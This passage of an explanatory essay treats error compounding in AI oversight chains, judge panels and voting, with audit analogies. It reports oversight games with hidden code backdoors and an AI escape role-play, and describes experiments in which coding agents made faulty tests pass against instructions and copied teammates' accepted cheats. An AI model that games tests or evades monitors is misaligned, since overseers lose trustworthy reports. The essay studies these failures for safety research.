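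People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. They read only what the model had read, which above the bottom level was other summaries rather than the book itself. Judging these pieces was over 50 times cheaper than having people read whole books, which took more than 12 hours each.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, but its average rating was much lower than that of human-written summaries. Whole-book ratings were significantly lower than the ratings for any of the separate steps. This did not surprise Wu and colleagues, because errors from every level end up in the final summary.

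The gap between the single-step ratings and the final ratings does not measure how much error each level added. People who rated a single step compared the summary only with its direct input, so a summary could score well while repeating a mistake from the level below. Those who rated the final summary had read the book and could count every inherited mistake. High ratings at each level therefore did not guarantee an accurate final summary, just as five clean component reports can leave errors that add up across the group.

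In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Anyone working from that summary alone could not spot the mistake. Omissions can also add up. The details that show resentment slowly building may each be too minor for a chapter summary, so a main theme of the book disappears even though no single omission was a serious error. This closely resembles aggregation risk in a group audit.

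The experiment also points to a weakness in the error-growth formula, which assumes that every evaluator introduces the same error e. The human raters agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Errors from lower levels apparently made the raters less reliable as well as giving them worse material. Training the model on all levels of the tree worked no better than training it on a small part near the bottom, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

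### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured evaluators directly by setting an overseer, the "Guard", against an adversary, the "Houdini", in four games. They used language models of different strengths in both roles and calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, from the results. A player rated 400 points above its opponent wins about ten games for every one it loses.

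They then asked how well a chain of overseers would do, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The last column shows the chance that every step succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Calculated success of the chain |
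|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players try to identify the one hidden opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with greater general ability, while adversaries gained almost nothing from it. In Backdoor Code, adversaries gained more than overseers, though mainly because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, which were no better hidden than those of weaker models.

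Engels and colleagues measured only single contests and did not run a chain in which one overseen model went on to oversee the next. The success rates for chains are products of estimated probabilities.

A simple case of their model shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, but the game favours overseers enough to make the two evenly matched. Overseeing the final system in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, both steps together succeed 90% of the time, and with six steps the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time, because each overseer faces an opponent only a little more capable than itself. But each step adds another chance to fail, and with twenty steps the success rate falls back to 92%. If the game gives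 overseers no advantage over equally capable opponents, a single step is best.

These products assume that steps fail independently, and Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink. For a fixed error rate per step, a chain in which every step must succeed is more likely to succeed if the steps tend to fail together. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that three successive AI judges, each 85% accurate, have a 39% chance of at least one error. If all three always erred on the same cases, the chance would be 15%. Like the figures for the oversight games, the 39% is calculated rather than observed. The review also proposes maximum error rates that depend on clinical risk, which resemble materiality for a whole group, and recommends redesigning any system that exceeds its limit.

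### A million steps without an error

In the longest chain tested, agents solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of completing it without a mistake.

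Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model saw the current position, the previous move and a strategy to follow. The system kept collecting answers for that move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

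1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With a 0.1% error rate per answer, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. With a 1% error rate, a lead of three gives 34%, and a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly, but the errors in individual votes were not fully independent. If every move had been equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The number was much higher when the software accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. The researchers therefore discarded such answers, reasoning that a model that rambles or ignores the format is probably confused. This reduced the number of double errors,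 but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

Voting fails if the model usually gets a particular move wrong. If 60% of its answers to one move are the same wrong answer, that answer wins 77% of the time when a three-vote lead is required and 98% when a ten-vote lead is required. One such move among the million would probably have ruined the run, and requiring a larger lead would have made this more likely.

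The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting. The model only had to carry out a strategy that Meyerson and colleagues supplied, and each move had a single right answer, so software could check whether the model's answers matched exactly. Written reviews of a research paper can't be compared this way, because two reviewers can vote on whether to accept the paper but will hardly ever write the same report.

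### A vote of three at every point

Without voting, independent errors of 1% each give the tree of 156 evaluators a 79% chance of at least one error.

Now replace each evaluator with three independent copies that take a majority vote. The vote is wrong if two or three copies are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%.

With three copies at each point, the chance that at least one of the 156 votes is wrong is about 4.5%, but this takes 468 evaluators instead of 156. With five copies at each point, the chance falls to 0.15%.

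The 4.5% is higher than the 1.2% for Christiano's version of the tree because a vote higher up in that version can correct a mistake below, whereas here one wrong vote anywhere counts as a failure.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A vote of three may not be this good if models often err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, so its main results concern models doing a task. One dataset had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with one time in three by chance. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

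Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that share many of their mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model it marks is right on 60. If the model also misses all 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of them, the judge will score the model 72 instead of 60. The study found that judges inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because the judge marked their right answers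 as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. They also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure their accuracy and how similar their mistakes were to each judge's. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

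An error shared between a judge and the system it evaluates affects oversight more directly than one shared between two judges, because the judge will tend to miss the same errors the system makes. In a group audit, the equivalent would be a component auditor who misunderstood an accounting rule in the same way as the subsidiary's bookkeeper. A second auditor with a different misunderstanding would be more useful than one who made fewer errors but shared the bookkeeper's.

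### Panels of judges

Two papers from 2026 measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39.

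A panel of k judges with an average correlation of r is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. For Kohli's panel, this is 2.2. The expression is the square of the aggregate multiple that the correlation formula allows for k components, so it also has a ceiling. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the nine judges had erred independently, with the same individual error rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, although some of these items are ambiguous enough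 for people to disagree. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten judges built from five small open models which response was better in each of 400 pairs. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The next table compares three other panels on the same pairs.

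| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from three different companies, yet pairs of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard. Kohli likewise found that models from different families were almost as strongly correlated as models from the same family.

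Adding small models to the leading ones made the panel's errors much less correlated, but the three leading models alone were still more accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). Independence helps only if the extra judges are also reasonably good, just as an unrelated audit firm adds little if it does poor work.

### What correlation does to the vote

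To see how such correlations would affect the 156 votes, suppose that a fraction r of the time the three copies at each point share a single outcome, all right or all wrong, and otherwise err independently. Each copy is still wrong 1% of the time, and r is also the correlation between the copies' errors.

| Correlation between copies | Chance that one vote of three is wrong | Chance that at least one of 156 votes is wrong |
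|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.08% | 12% |
| 0.21 (ten judges from small open models) | 0.23% | 31% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's nine judges) | 0.41% | 47% |
| 0.56 (three leading models) | 0.57% | 59% |
| 1 | 1% | 79% |

Voting still helps at a correlation of 0.39, but the risk is about ten times the figure calculated for independent errors. Using five copies at each point instead of three lowers the risk only from 47% to 46%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from errors that every copy shares.

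Measured votes show the same pattern. The three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were each right about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but the actual majority was right 93.3% of the time. The vote removed only about a sixth of a typical judge's errors. The model behind the table predicts 94.7%, which is within sampling error of the measured figure for 400 pairs.

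The average correlation does not fully determine the vote's error rate, because it describes pairs and the vote depends on all three copies. At a correlation of 0.39 and a 1% error rate, a vote of three could be wrong anywhere from 0.40% to 1.19% of the time. The rate is lowest if all three copies err whenever two do, and highest if only two ever err together, because two wrong copies are enough to outvote the third. In the worst case, the vote is less reliable than a single evaluator, and the chance of at least one error among the 156 rises to 85%. Hossain and colleagues observe that in larger panels, if a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

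The table's correlations also come from judges that were wrong between 8% and 37% of the time. Evaluators that are wrong only 1% of the time might share more or fewer of their errors. The table treats the 156 votes as independent. If a single blind spot affects many votes, fewer trees will contain errors, but each of those trees will contain more.

### Errors that spread between agents

A model can also repeat an error because it has seen another model make it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents doing programming tasks. Each program had one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

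Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly; Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The tasks may explain some of that difference, because on one problem no agent cheated at all. The evidence that exposure causes cheating is stronger in the smaller experiments, where Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Nearly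 every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled accepted, and most still copied it when it was labelled rejected.

Suppose three agents vote on a solution, and each would cheat 7% of the time on its own. If they work separately, at least two of them cheat 1.4% of the time. If they work in turn, and each cheats 94% of the time after seeing an earlier agent cheat, at least two cheat about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 7% rate for a single agent.

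Communication can also reduce errors. In networks where honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% where honest agents stayed silent. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was recorded as accepted. Communication between component auditors carries a similar risk, because one team's lenient conclusion may encourage others to be lenient.

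In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI evaluator read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an error rate of 0.6%, below the 1% assumed for the tree of 156. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid did not test whether evaluators copy one another's verdicts in the same way, but a designer who wants three independent votes has good reason to hide each verdict until all three evaluators have voted.
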